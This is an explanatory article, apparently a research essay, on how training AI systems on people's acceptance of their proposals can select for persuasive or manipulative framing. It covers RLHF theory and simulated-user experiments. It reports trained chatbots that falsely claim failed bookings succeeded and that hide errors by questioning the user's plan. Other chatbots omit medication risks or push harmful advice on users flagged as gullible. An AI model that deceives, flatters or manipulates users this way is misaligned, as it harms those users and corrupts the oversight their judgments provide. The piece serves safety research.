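# Whether AI systems learn to persuade when people's answers to their questions are used in training

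## What happens when an AI system asks a person to choose

Some AI systems work on tasks for hours or days, stopping at times to ask a person to choose an option or approve a plan. Developers can use these answers to train the system. This training rewards the system for getting its proposals accepted, and people may accept a proposal because it is good or because of how it is worded. AI safety researchers worry that a system could become skilled at wording proposals so that people accept them.

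In a hypothetical case, a company gives a research system the mission of making a rechargeable battery last longer. After two days of reading papers and running simulations, the system has narrowed the work to two subproblems, a film that builds up on the surface of an electrode and tiny cracks that open inside it. There is time for only one. The system writes to its supervisor, an engineer, to describe both subproblems and ask which to pursue. It recommends the film, and she picks it.

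Real systems already come close to this. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* recounts how the microbiologist José Penadés described a problem about antibiotic resistance to Co-Scientist, the company's research agent, in 2024. Within two days he had five possible explanations, ranked by priority. The first was the one his laboratory had spent most of a decade working out and had not yet published. Users could not steer a Co-Scientist run in conversation while it was under way. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) presents a research system designed to return results in minutes, so that scientists can redirect the work as findings come in. If such systems stop to ask more often, there will be more answers to collect.

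### The parts of the exchange

A decision point is the moment when the system stops and asks. The query outcome is the engineer's answer, which is either the option she chose or her acceptance or rejection of a plan. The framing is everything about how the system presents the options, but not the options themselves. The system could have written that the film is a well-understood problem with two proven approaches, while the cracks remain speculative. It could also have written that ten years of work on the film have brought small gains and that hardly anyone has tried the cracks. Both descriptions could be true of the same two subproblems, but the first favors the film and the second favors the cracks.

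Framing also includes order, emphasis, omissions and defaults. "I will start on the film tomorrow unless you object" sets a default, and defaults can strongly affect what people choose. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that organ donor registrations rise greatly when people have to opt out instead of opting in, although the choice is the same. Every message has some framing, since something has to come first. Co-Scientist's ranking was also a framing, and it was useful because the top item was right. The worry is how training might change the framing over time.

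The company can use the engineer's answer in two ways. It can use the answer only to direct the work, in which case the system turns to the film and the underlying model doesn't change. Choosing the cracks instead would have made no difference to the messages other engineers receive next month. Or the company can also store the system's message with her answer and train on the pair, much as some makers of coding assistants train on which suggestions programmers accept. Her answer then affects how the system writes to everyone.

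### How an answer turns into reward

Given the same two subproblems, the system could write many different messages, some more likely than others. Its policy is the rule that sets those probabilities. Reward is a number that scores what the system did, and reinforcement learning is a family of methods that adjust the policy to make high-reward outputs more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat that starts by switching the heater on and off at random. It gets one point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and nothing otherwise. After many rounds of trial and error, it learns to heat the room when it is cold and stop when it is warm. This can go wrong if the heater is right next to the thermometer, because the policy that earns the most points is then one that warms the thermometer, not necessarily the room.

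An engineer's answer can serve directly as the reward, with one point if she takes the recommendation and none if she does not. It can also be used indirectly, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has become standard for language models. Lambert divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a language model to answer questions rather than merely continue the text it is given. They then collect people's preferences between outputs and use them to train a reward model, which predicts human judgments and can therefore score any output without a human present. Finally, the language model writes many outputs, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring outputs more likely. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process that also includes problems with checkable answers.

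The preferences in the second step often come from annotators, who are paid to compare outputs. The battery engineer's answer at the decision point is user feedback, a by-product of her work to build a better battery. Either kind of signal can train a reward model, but a user has usually scrutinized the wording much less than an annotator has.

In RLHF, the reward usually goes to a whole response rather than to its separate words. When the engineer accepts, training rewards the entire message, including the choice of subproblem, the evidence, the order, and the phrase "well-charted". If that phrase tends to accompany acceptance over thousands of messages, training can make it more common whether or not it helped anyone choose well. Lambert describes what preference training adds to a model as largely style, and style is a large part of framing.

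Carroll and colleagues would say that such training creates an incentive, by which they mean only that a behavior increases the system's reward. The system may not learn to exploit that incentive if there is too little data or training, or if the model is too weak. A system trained this way could therefore learn to win acceptance, but only evidence can show whether it does and how strongly.

### Informing, persuading, manipulating and agreeing

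Many messages that influence the engineer's choice are unobjectionable. Suppose the system reports that three groups have worked on the film, that the best of them recovered four percent of the lost capacity, and that either subproblem would take about three weeks. The message informs her by giving her the facts relevant to the choice, without favoring one answer.

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines persuasion as any influence on a belief or action that a person could at least in theory resist. It divides persuasion into rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and manipulation, which exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. For example, people tend to weigh a loss more heavily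 than a gain of the same size, so a message that calls the cracks "three weeks we might never get back" draws on a bias, while a plain estimate of three weeks would not.

A manipulative message can be entirely true. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane and brings up real, recent crashes. Deception, which creates a false belief, is a special case of manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes manipulation from coercion, which forcibly restricts the options, and from nudging, which changes how the choice is set up, as the organ donor form does.

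In practice these boundaries are unclear, as El-Sayed and colleagues admit. Their example is a fitness coach who cites solid health research and shames the client's body in the same conversation. Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as deliberate, but it is unclear what that would mean for a policy that training has nudged toward one phrase over another. Carroll and colleagues suggest attributing intent to a system only where one can understand it as reasoning or planning about the effects of its behavior, and they concede that there is no agreed way to measure this.

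Learned persuasion is a tendency, acquired in training, to present options in ways that raise acceptance without making the options better. A phrase that became common because it was rewarded counts, whether or not the system planned to persuade anyone. The definition includes some harmless skills, since a system that learns to explain a good option clearly will also get more acceptances. Whether a case is harmful depends on whether people make worse choices. Across nine studies with 10,101 participants, Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict whether it changed people's beliefs or behavior, so it would be a mistake to look only for suspicious phrases. Training that rewards acceptance reinforces whatever gets people to accept, with or without such cues.

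A system can also get a yes by recommending what the person already wants. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) broadly defines sycophancy as agreement with users even when the agreement is unwarranted. Researchers have measured different things under that name, including assent to false claims, support for a user's side in a personal quarrel, and failure to question how a user has described a situation. In each case the output moves toward the person's view, whereas in persuasion the person's view moves toward the output. If the engineer has said for months that the film is the real problem, a system that recommends the film for that reason is being sycophantic. If she had leaned toward the cracks and the message changed her mind, it persuaded her. In both cases the stored record shows that the system recommended the film and she chose it,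 so training on that record alone rewards both behaviors without distinguishing them.

Sycophancy and persuasion do seem to have different effects. *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 616 participants talked aloud with the language model GPT-4o for up to twelve minutes about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. The model was instructed to hold one of the two positions in some conversations and had no assigned position in others. Participants' opinions shifted toward whichever position the model had been told to hold, though more strongly when it was the pro-feminist one. Sycophancy appeared in nearly all the conversations and was associated with how people felt about the conversation, but not with opinion change. The lack of association with opinion change is limited evidence, because a trait that almost every conversation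 shares leaves little variation to compare. Still, the model could evidently flatter people and shift their opinions in the same conversation, so a low score on one doesn't guarantee a low score on the other.

### The case for systems that do not model people

To word a message so that this engineer accepts it, a system needs some grasp of how engineers respond. A human model is any representation inside an AI system of how people think, judge or respond, whether developers built it in or the system learned it in training. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar, then at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, argued that researchers should put more effort into systems that work without human models. They were writing about artificial general intelligence, a system able to handle most intellectual tasks, but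 their reasoning also applies to less capable systems.

Kumar and Garrabrant's main example is a transit network for a new city. Engineers want an AI system to design it but are not quite sure that the system is safe, so they first test it on invented data for an invented city, and then on stranger data. The designs look reasonable and come with metrics and supporting arguments. If the system models things like passengers per hour and tunnels but not what its examiners approve of, a design that looks good is strong evidence of a good design. If it also models what the examiners approve of, its designs will partly suit the city and partly suit the examiners. This is worrying when the examiners would approve of a design that doesn't suit the city, especially if a bad design that looks good is easier to produce than a good one. Kumar and Garrabrant say that the engineers then no longer have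 an independent audit. They compare it to an exam, where a score is better evidence of what a student knows if the student learned the material than if they practiced on past papers.

The battery engineer is in the same position as the examiners. Her judgment is the check on what the system proposes, but once her answers go into training, the system has also been trained on that judgment.

A second argument is that developers make mistakes, so the system they end up with may differ a little from the one they designed. "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space," Kumar and Garrabrant write. The knowledge of people that lets a system serve them also lets it predict which errors they will overlook, so a slight deviation could turn a system that serves people into one that manipulates them. Garrabrant returned to the point in 2021, suggesting that with decades of work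 researchers might learn to look inside a system and tell thoughts about physics from thoughts about people. But he saw no hope of telling a system that models people to help them from one that models people to manipulate them. On this view, the safest approach is to keep AI systems from modelling people at all.

That line is hard to maintain, and Kumar and Garrabrant spend much of their essay explaining why. A transit network is for people, so its designer needs to know something about them. Even abstract puzzles contain traces of the people who wrote them. A system working on such tasks can therefore form implicit human models that nobody asked for. They thought a system trained in a computer-generated world would be much less likely to form these models than one trained on human text and video. Today's language models learn from enormous amounts of human text, so the battery system has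 very probably been trained on more writing about how engineers argue than its supervisor has read.

Removing the human model would not remove all pressure toward fooling the examiners either. Suppose the transit system produces a flawed design, the engineers notice, and they rework the system until its designs pass. They remove the flaws they notice but not the ones they miss, so the process drifts toward designs that get past them. This is outer-loop selection, pressure from developers choosing which versions to keep. In-loop selection is pressure from the training algorithm itself. Kumar and Garrabrant consider outer-loop selection the weaker of the two, mostly because it acts less often. An algorithm may adjust a policy many thousands of times while a team compares a handful of versions. The weaker pressure can still matter. Carroll and colleagues make a similar observation about recommender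 systems, the software that picks what people see on social media, where repeated retraining and tuning might favor manipulative strategies that raise profits even if no single training run aims at them. In the battery case, a company could leave every answer out of training and still apply outer-loop selection by keeping whichever version had the most recommendations accepted.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, did not think that avoiding human models was promising. People can oversee an AI system by its results alone, or they can also examine and correct its reasoning. Shah considered the second kind of oversight a major source of safety, but a system overseen this way will learn about its overseers, because it is trained partly to satisfy them. To keep human models out, developers would have to stop supervising the system's reasoning and accept any reasoning that produces good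 results. Garrabrant agreed that this was a real danger, though of a different kind, and their remaining disagreement was mainly about how well oversight can work. Shah also doubted that systems with little information about what people want could be very useful.

He did agree that the task makes a difference. Selling things requires a rich model of people whatever the training method, while physics requires little, and he favored steering AI toward work like physics. The battery system falls between the two. It works on chemistry, but at every decision point it has to convince an engineer, and her answers carry information about what convinces her. That suggests a remedy much narrower than a ban on human models. The system still asks the engineer to choose, but the developers arrange training so that the outcomes of its queries do not affect the updates made to it. Several proposed designs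 withhold outcomes in roughly this way, which discards a plentiful source of information about what users want. Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on whether training on query outcomes in fact teaches a system to persuade and, if it does, whether withholding them is enough to prevent it.

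## Theory: how rewarding acceptance selects persuasive wording

A system can learn persuasive wording if its wording varies by chance, people accept some wordings more often than others, and training makes accepted messages more likely. The system does not have to plan to persuade anyone, and developers do not have to build in a model of people.

In an invented example, the battery company's system now works for many engineers and words its recommendations in one of two ways. Neutral wording gives only the estimates for both subproblems, while loaded wording adds that the alternative could be "three weeks we might never get back". Engineers accept 50 percent of the neutral messages and 70 percent of the loaded ones. The recommended options are equally good under both wordings, so the difference comes from the wording alone. The starting policy uses loaded wording 20 percent of the time.

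### One update

Many reinforcement learning methods estimate the policy gradient, which is the direction in which to adjust a policy so that its average reward goes up. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives the formula for a coding assistant that earns reward when programmers accept its suggestions:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s,\;a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, R(s,a)\big]$$

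Here θ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and J(θ) is the average reward the policy receives with them. The situation s is the information available to the system when it writes, such as the state of the battery project, and a is the message. The reward R(s,a) is one if the engineer accepts and zero if she does not. π(a | s) is the probability that the policy writes that message in that situation, and the gradient of its logarithm is the direction to move the parameters to make the message more likely. The 𝔼 means an average over situations and over the messages that the current policy writes. Training therefore moves the parameters to make each message more likely in proportion to the reward it received.

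In 1,000 messages from the example, the policy writes 200 loaded and 800 neutral ones, and engineers accept 140 and 400 of them. If the policy has only one parameter, the log-odds of using loaded wording, each accepted loaded message pushes it up by 0.8 and each accepted neutral message pushes it down by 0.2. The sizes differ because the logarithm measures proportional change, and wording already used in 80 percent of messages can't grow much in proportion. The pushes total 112 upward and 80 downward, so loaded wording becomes more common. This happens even though engineers accepted almost three times as many neutral messages, because they accepted neutral messages at a lower rate.

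This arithmetic includes neither the engineers' reasons nor any aim on the system's part. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, describes training in similar terms in its "behavioral selection model." Under this model, training favors a pattern in a system's cognition to the extent that the pattern leads to behavior that causes the pattern to be selected. The pattern can be as simple as a tendency to close every open bracket in code, and it need not be part of a coherent long-term goal.

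The system may still form a model of the people it asks. Jain notes that the coding assistant's developers never explicitly trained it to predict acceptance, but that it presumably learned to do so internally, since its reward depended on it. A system that starts with only random variation in phrasing could similarly come to represent which engineers respond to which phrases.

### How far the wording shifts

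One update changes little. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out where a long series of updates leads under the objective that developers commonly use in RLHF. Training seeks a high reward but also pays a price for moving away from the starting policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

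Here x is the prompt, y is the response and r is the reward. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities have moved from those of the starting policy, π_base. β sets the optimization pressure, and a larger β means a weaker penalty for moving away from π_base. The policy that solves this problem multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^{βr} and rescales the results to sum to one.

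Now let g be any bounded measure of behavior, for instance one when a message is loaded and zero when it is neutral. Shapira and colleagues prove that its average changes by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\big(g,\, e^{\beta r}\big)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[e^{\beta r}\big]$$

Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together, so a behavior becomes more common exactly when it tends to accompany high reward among the responses the starting policy produces. Because the rescaling constant Z is always positive, it affects the size of the change but not its direction.

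The theorem covers any bounded measure of behavior, but Shapira and colleagues apply it only to sycophancy, which they define as endorsing a false belief that the user has signaled. Extending the theorem to framing does not change the algebra, but their evidence about which responses earn high reward does not apply to framing.

When the reward is the probability of acceptance, the odds of loaded against neutral wording in the battery example grow by a factor of e^{0.2β}. The loaded share rises from 20 percent to about 40 percent at a pressure of β = 5, and to 65 percent at β = 10. The effect of a given pressure depends on the scale of the reward. If the company counted an acceptance as ten points instead of one, a pressure of 0.5 would have the same effect as 5 does here.

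For a behavior that is either present or absent, the covariance splits into two parts:

$$\text{change} = \frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

In this formula, p is the share of responses that show the behavior at the start, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^{βr} among responses with and without it. The factor p(1−p) is largest when the policy shows the behavior half the time and zero when it always or never does. Shapira and colleagues point out that a model so confident in its answer that the user's opinion doesn't change it therefore has almost no sycophancy for training to amplify. Under weak pressure, the formula simplifies to approximately β times the covariance of the behavior and the reward itself. In the example, this approximation gives a change of 3.2 percentage points at a pressure of 1, compared with an exact change of 3.4 points.

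Developers can also apply pressure without changing the model at all. In best-of-N selection, the system drafts N responses, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Shapira and colleagues show that the behavior then changes by

$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\big(g,\, U^{N-1}\big)$$

where U is the fraction of the starting policy's drafts that score no higher than the one in question. Only a draft's rank matters here, so a tiny advantage has the same effect as a large one if it is consistent. Suppose the reward model scored every loaded message slightly above every neutral one. An engineer would then get a neutral message only when all N drafts were neutral, and the loaded share would be 59 percent with four drafts and 83 percent with eight.

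Shapira and colleagues assume that training reaches the exact optimum, which real training does not. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) derives a covariance law without this assumption. Any single update multiplies the probability of each output by some factor, and the resulting change in a trait's frequency equals the covariance between the trait and that factor. Biologists use the same law, the Price equation, to track traits under natural selection. The law explains a change after it has happened and can't forecast a whole training run, but it applies however the developers produced the update.

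Soubki and colleagues also tested how training can spread a behavior that the reward does not directly target. They trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers. Each question came with a suggested answer from "another person", and the suggestions were right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the run. When at least half of the suggestions had been right, so that following them had often led to reward, the trained models followed almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. When 10 or 25 percent had been right, suggestions had almost no effect on the final models. A confident phrase could spread in the same way if it first appeared mostly alongside good options. Training might then make it common in recommendations of poor options too, where it could mislead. This is a conjecture, since the experiment had no person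 to persuade.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on several reinforcement learning pipelines.

### How raters' bias enters the reward

So far the reward has been the engineers' acceptance rate. In RLHF a reward model stands in for people, and it learns from comparisons. Most reward models assume that the probability of a rater preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores, a rule known as the Bradley–Terry model:

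$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(y'))}}$$

Under this rule, the score difference is the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer the first response. If raters pick loaded over neutral wording 60 percent of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1, and the loaded message scores 0.41 higher. Shapira and colleagues measure rater bias as the average of these log-odds over pairs in which one response agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. When the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' choices, this average equals the gap in mean reward between agreeing and correcting. Optimization then amplifies a bias already in the comparisons.

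Loaded wording can win most comparisons without producing a positive gap, because log-odds give a lot of weight to lopsided losses. If nine in ten loaded messages beat neutral ones 60 percent of the time, and the remaining tenth are so crude that they win only 2 percent, loaded wording wins 54 percent of comparisons overall but has a slightly lower average score. Its share would fall under very weak pressure. At a pressure of 1, its share would rise from 20 to about 25 percent, because training nearly eliminates the crude messages and makes the subtle ones more common. Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that the direction of change can reverse as the pressure grows, because the effect of strong pressure depends on the best-scoring responses rather than the average ones.

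Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that raters may favor responses that match their own beliefs. This bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because independent raters would often not share that person's misconception. They have not tested this. At a decision point, the same engineer briefs the system, reads its proposal and judges it, so if they are right, her answers are a worse source of reward than a stranger's ratings.

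Their experiments measured how often reward models favor agreement. They used factual questions with a user's doubt or mistaken guess added. For each question, a language model wrote 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that kept to the facts, and publicly available reward models scored all 128. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. Best-of-N selection made responses more sycophantic on those questions as N grew, and less sycophantic on the rest. A model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the version it started from.

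These results support the predicted link between reward and behavior, and show that correction earned the higher reward on most questions. The 30 to 40 percent figure is less certain than the link, because the researchers used different instructions to obtain the agreeing and correcting responses. The reward models may have scored the agreeing responses higher partly for their encouraging tone. The largest reward model had about 7 billion parameters, and commercial ones are often much larger.

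Shapira and colleagues propose a remedy that leaves the rest of the reward alone. On prompts with a false belief, training subtracts a penalty from the reward of every response that agrees, just large enough to keep agreement from becoming more common than in the starting policy:

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

They prove that among all policies meeting this condition, the penalty yields the policy closest to what RLHF would otherwise have produced. In the battery example, the penalty for loaded wording would be 0.2, equal to its advantage in acceptance, so the loaded share would stay at 20 percent. Soubki and colleagues suggest a similar penalty for any unwanted trait.

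The difficulty is detecting the behavior during training. Shapira and colleagues warn that users often convey their stance through selective framing, that any practical detector will make errors, and that training against the detector may teach the model to exploit those errors. This is a bigger obstacle for framing than for sycophancy, because checking the facts can expose a false belief but not a loaded message that is accurate. If training penalized only known loaded phrases, the model could still learn to use others.

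### Imitating accepted proposals

A developer might hope to avoid this by replacing reinforcement learning with supervised training on apparently good examples. The company could train the model to imitate only the proposals that engineers accepted, without using a reward.

But training still selects accepted messages. If acceptance earns a reward of one and rejection earns zero, rejected messages drop out of the policy gradient formula, leaving only the gradient for imitating accepted ones. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) classes training on positive examples alone as supervised learning weighted by reward, and *Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (2025) derives the same connection for models that learn from their own correct solutions. Conversely, *RL in Name Only?* (2025) argues that GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt,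 amounts under common assumptions to repeated supervised training on filtered outputs, including negative examples.

In the battery example, engineers accept 540 of the first 1,000 messages, and 140 of these are loaded. A model that faithfully imitates the accepted messages will use loaded wording 26 percent of the time. If the company then collects new messages from this model and repeats the procedure, each round multiplies the odds of loaded wording by 1.4, which is the acceptance rate for loaded messages (0.7) divided by the rate for the others (0.5). After ten rounds, 88 percent of the messages are loaded.

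| Loaded share at the start | Pressure 5 | Pressure 10 | One round of imitation | Ten rounds of imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 7% | 1% | 23% |
| 20% | 40% | 65% | 26% | 88% |
| 50% | 73% | 88% | 58% | 97% |

The share keeps growing only if training uses new messages. Training repeatedly on the first 540 would leave it at 26 percent. Filtering the data once therefore makes a small change, but a company that does so with every release makes a large one over time, even though no single round would look alarming.

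*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this. In its setup, a user sees several outputs and picks one, with better-liked outputs more likely to be picked, and the next model trains only on the picked outputs. When the user chooses among very many outputs, t rounds of this procedure give the same policy as RLHF at a pressure of t, even though training uses no reward scores or rejected outputs. Average reward rises every round as long as outputs differ in reward, and in the end the model produces only the best-liked kind of output.

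Mixing in other data slows the process. Ferbach and colleagues show that when part of the training data comes from a fixed source, the policy stays within a bounded distance of that source, although its average reward still ends up higher than at the start. If half of the battery system's training data always came from a fixed set in which 20 percent of messages are loaded, the loaded share would settle at about 27 percent instead of climbing toward 100. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to users whose tastes drift toward whatever the model produces. Without fixed data, an output that starts with a sufficient advantage takes over completely, and users come to prefer it. With a large enough share of fixed data, the system settles into the same stable mixture of outputs wherever it began. The drift in taste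 is an assumption of the model, so engineers might grow fonder of loaded wording or tire of it.

### When the argument fails

If wording does not affect acceptance, training cannot select for it. Wording may have almost no effect where engineers test each proposal before answering, or where they made up their minds beforehand. Selection is also slow when the effect is small. If engineers accepted 51 percent of loaded messages instead of 70, the odds of a loaded message would grow by only 2 percent per round of imitation and would take 35 rounds to double. With few messages per round, chance could easily hide or reverse such a small effect.

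Selection also needs variation. Soubki and colleagues confirmed in a simulation that a trait absent from every output stays absent, however strongly it would have gone with reward. A company could try to keep persuasive wording from spreading by forcing every proposal into a fixed template, but the system would still choose what to put in each field. Language models that write freely are unlikely to lack variation, because they are trained on so much human text. *Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Meterez and colleagues, 2025) found that reinforcement learning amplifies behaviors that models picked up in pretraining, their first and longest stage of learning from text. Starting out rare mostly delays a trait's spread. Loaded wording that begins at 20 percent becomes the majority after five rounds of imitation, and at 1 percent it takes fourteen, provided that the wording appears in the samples at all.

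The argument can also fail if the quality of an option affects acceptance more than the wording does. Suppose that a good option raises acceptance by 40 points and loaded wording by only 10, and that the system uses loaded wording mainly to sell poor options. Loaded messages then have a lower acceptance rate overall, so training reduces them along with the poor options, as a developer would want. This may not last, because once most proposals are good, the remaining difference in acceptance comes from the wording. Suppose neutral messages are accepted 70 percent of the time for good options and 30 percent for poor ones, and loaded messages 80 and 40 percent. If half of all proposals are good at the start, and 10 percent of the good and 30 percent of the poor ones carry loaded wording, the overall loaded share falls from 20 to 18 percent over the first three rounds of imitation. It then climbs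 to 30 percent after ten rounds and 62 percent after twenty. An evaluation in the third round would have found better proposals and plainer wording than at the start.

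## Experiments with simulated users

Testing this theory on the public would mean letting a model learn by trial and error what gets people to say yes. The closest controlled test, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), used language models to simulate the users instead.

### Training on thumbs up and thumbs down

Chat products mostly collect approval as a thumbs up or thumbs down on a single response, not as comparisons between responses. Williams and colleagues therefore used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which needs only single responses labeled good or bad and makes the good ones more likely and the bad ones less likely. In each round of training, the current model held thousands of conversations, and a simulated user rated its responses from 1 to 10. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations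 counted as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. The researchers trained the model on these two groups, then repeated the process with the updated model until the ratings stopped rising.

The experiments trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already undergone safety training. In most of them, another copy of the same model played the user. The simulated user's rating was an average of the ten possible scores, weighted by how likely it was to give each one, so even a slightly more pleasing response could rank higher. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 130,000 opening situations, and none came up twice in the same run, so the model being trained had to learn strategies that worked on new users.

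In early experiments, the researchers trained models to imitate the best-rated conversations and left out the worst. As the mathematics of imitation would suggest, this did not prevent the problem. The results were similar, although training was slower and less reliable.

There were four environments. In therapy-talk, a user drawn to something harmful, such as gambling or theft, confides in a therapy chatbot. In political-questions, the user asks about a political topic in a way that reveals which side they are on. The trained models encouraged the gambling and endorsed the users' political views, however extreme. This is mostly sycophancy, since the users already wanted those answers. In the other two environments, the user is closer to making a decision.

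### An undecided user and a failed booking

In action-advice, a user asks a chatbot about something risky they are considering. One user has had an organ transplant and is tempted to skip a day of the medication that prevents rejection. After the chatbot replies, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, estimates how likely the user is to go ahead, and the simulation picks the user's decision at random using that probability. Users who go ahead come back pleased and tend to give higher ratings. The chatbot's reward therefore depends on what the user decides, as it would if the battery company trained on its engineers' choices.

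The trained chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks. It told the transplant patient that one missed dose wouldn't make a huge difference, and the patient skipped it. Over the course of training, users in this environment became much more likely to take the harmful action. The chatbot's instructions described a compassionate assistant that guides people toward positive thinking and problem-solving, and did not tell it to leave out drawbacks. The users were unsure what to do, so the chatbot was doing more than agreeing with them.

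In the booking-assistance task, the user wants a flight, a hotel room, a restaurant table or an event ticket. The chatbot tries to book it with a software tool, which returns an error that the user cannot see. Simulated users dislike errors, so a chatbot that admits to one tends to get a low rating. The instructions state that users will not know about an error unless the chatbot mentions it, but they also prohibit giving ticket details that did not come from a successful search.

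Williams and colleagues found that the trained chatbot avoided admitting the error in three ways. Sometimes it claimed that the booking had gone through, and sometimes it ignored the error and asked for more information. It also learned to cast doubt on the plan itself, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to go to New York in this weather. If the user gives up on the trip, the chatbot doesn't have to mention the failed booking.

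The battery system could do something similar. If its simulations of the cracks crashed, it could report the crash, or it could describe the cracks as speculative and recommend the film. An engineer who then picked the film would have no reason to ask about the simulations. This could happen even to an engineer who isn't gullible, because almost no one supervising an agent that works for days can see everything it did.

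The starting model behaved well except in some action-advice conversations. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training and then grew more extreme. This surprised the researchers, because the best-rated responses often went against the model's safety training, and KTO could find them only through random variation in the model's outputs. The behavior also spread between tasks. A model trained only on action-advice consistently lied about bookings when the researchers tried it in booking-assistance.

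The same training also made Google's Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters significantly more harmful, even though the researchers had tuned it less for them. All these models are much weaker than the leading models of 2026, and the experiments do not show how a stronger model would respond to the same ratings. Williams and colleagues expect better training methods to produce more effective manipulation, especially over long conversations. They tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and produced no more harm than it had with one or two turns.

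*CONSCIENTIA* (2026) provides some further evidence that longer conversations matter. It describes a simulation of New York City in which some language-model agents try to steer others off course. Of the agents that at first rejected a malicious suggestion, 84.6 percent were eventually manipulated, and manipulation was more common in longer conversations. The targets were language models, which may give in more easily than people do. But if people behave at all similarly, an engineer's first refusal may be a poor predictor of what she will accept after further discussion.

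### Picking out susceptible users

In the first experiments, harmful behavior could earn good ratings from every user. Williams and colleagues considered this unrealistic for therapy-talk, where many real people would prefer a hard truth to encouragement. They therefore divided the users into a susceptible ("gameable") group and a group that rewarded good advice. The chatbot could see notes on each user, supposedly from earlier conversations. The notes described susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

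Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users while treating the rest appropriately. In one of the paper's examples, a chef called Mateo has yelled at his sous chef and snapped at his wife, and wants to stop. When the notes describe him as independent, the chatbot praises him for facing the problem and offers to explore its causes. When they describe him as gullible, it responds to the same message by telling him that his staff and family are weak and that he needs to assert his dominance.

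The notes matter because encouragement has a cost. Suppose it raises the rating by G points with a susceptible user and lowers it by L points with anyone else. If the model can't tell users apart and a share p of them is susceptible, encouraging everyone pays only when

$$pG > (1-p)L$$

If half of the users are susceptible, G only has to exceed L, but if 2 percent are, G has to be more than 49 times as large as L. A model that can identify the susceptible users doesn't face this tradeoff, because it can encourage only them.

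Further experiments, with equal numbers of both kinds of user, showed that the model needs little information to target susceptible users. In one, the only difference in the notes was that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than when the notes described people as gullible. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the model more careful at first. In another experiment, both groups began with identical messages, so the model could learn about a user only from the conversation. The model made more mistakes, but 75 percent of its conversations with susceptible users were harmful, compared with 20 percent of those with other users.

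In a post about the work, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs*, the researchers argue that the number of susceptible users probably matters more than their share. A language model can learn about Paris even though very little of its training text concerns Paris. If a product collected a million ratings and 2 percent came from susceptible users, the model would still have 20,000 examples to learn from. Paid annotators are harder to target, because the model usually has no information about who will judge its output. A system that has worked with the same engineers for months would know a lot about them, including which ones tend to approve plans without checking the numbers.

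### How the models explained their advice

Williams and colleagues also examined what a trained model wrote when they asked it to reason before answering. The model came from a therapy-talk run in which 10 percent of users were susceptible. Its training had not included written reasoning, and for this test they instructed it to keep questioning its motives for responding as it did.

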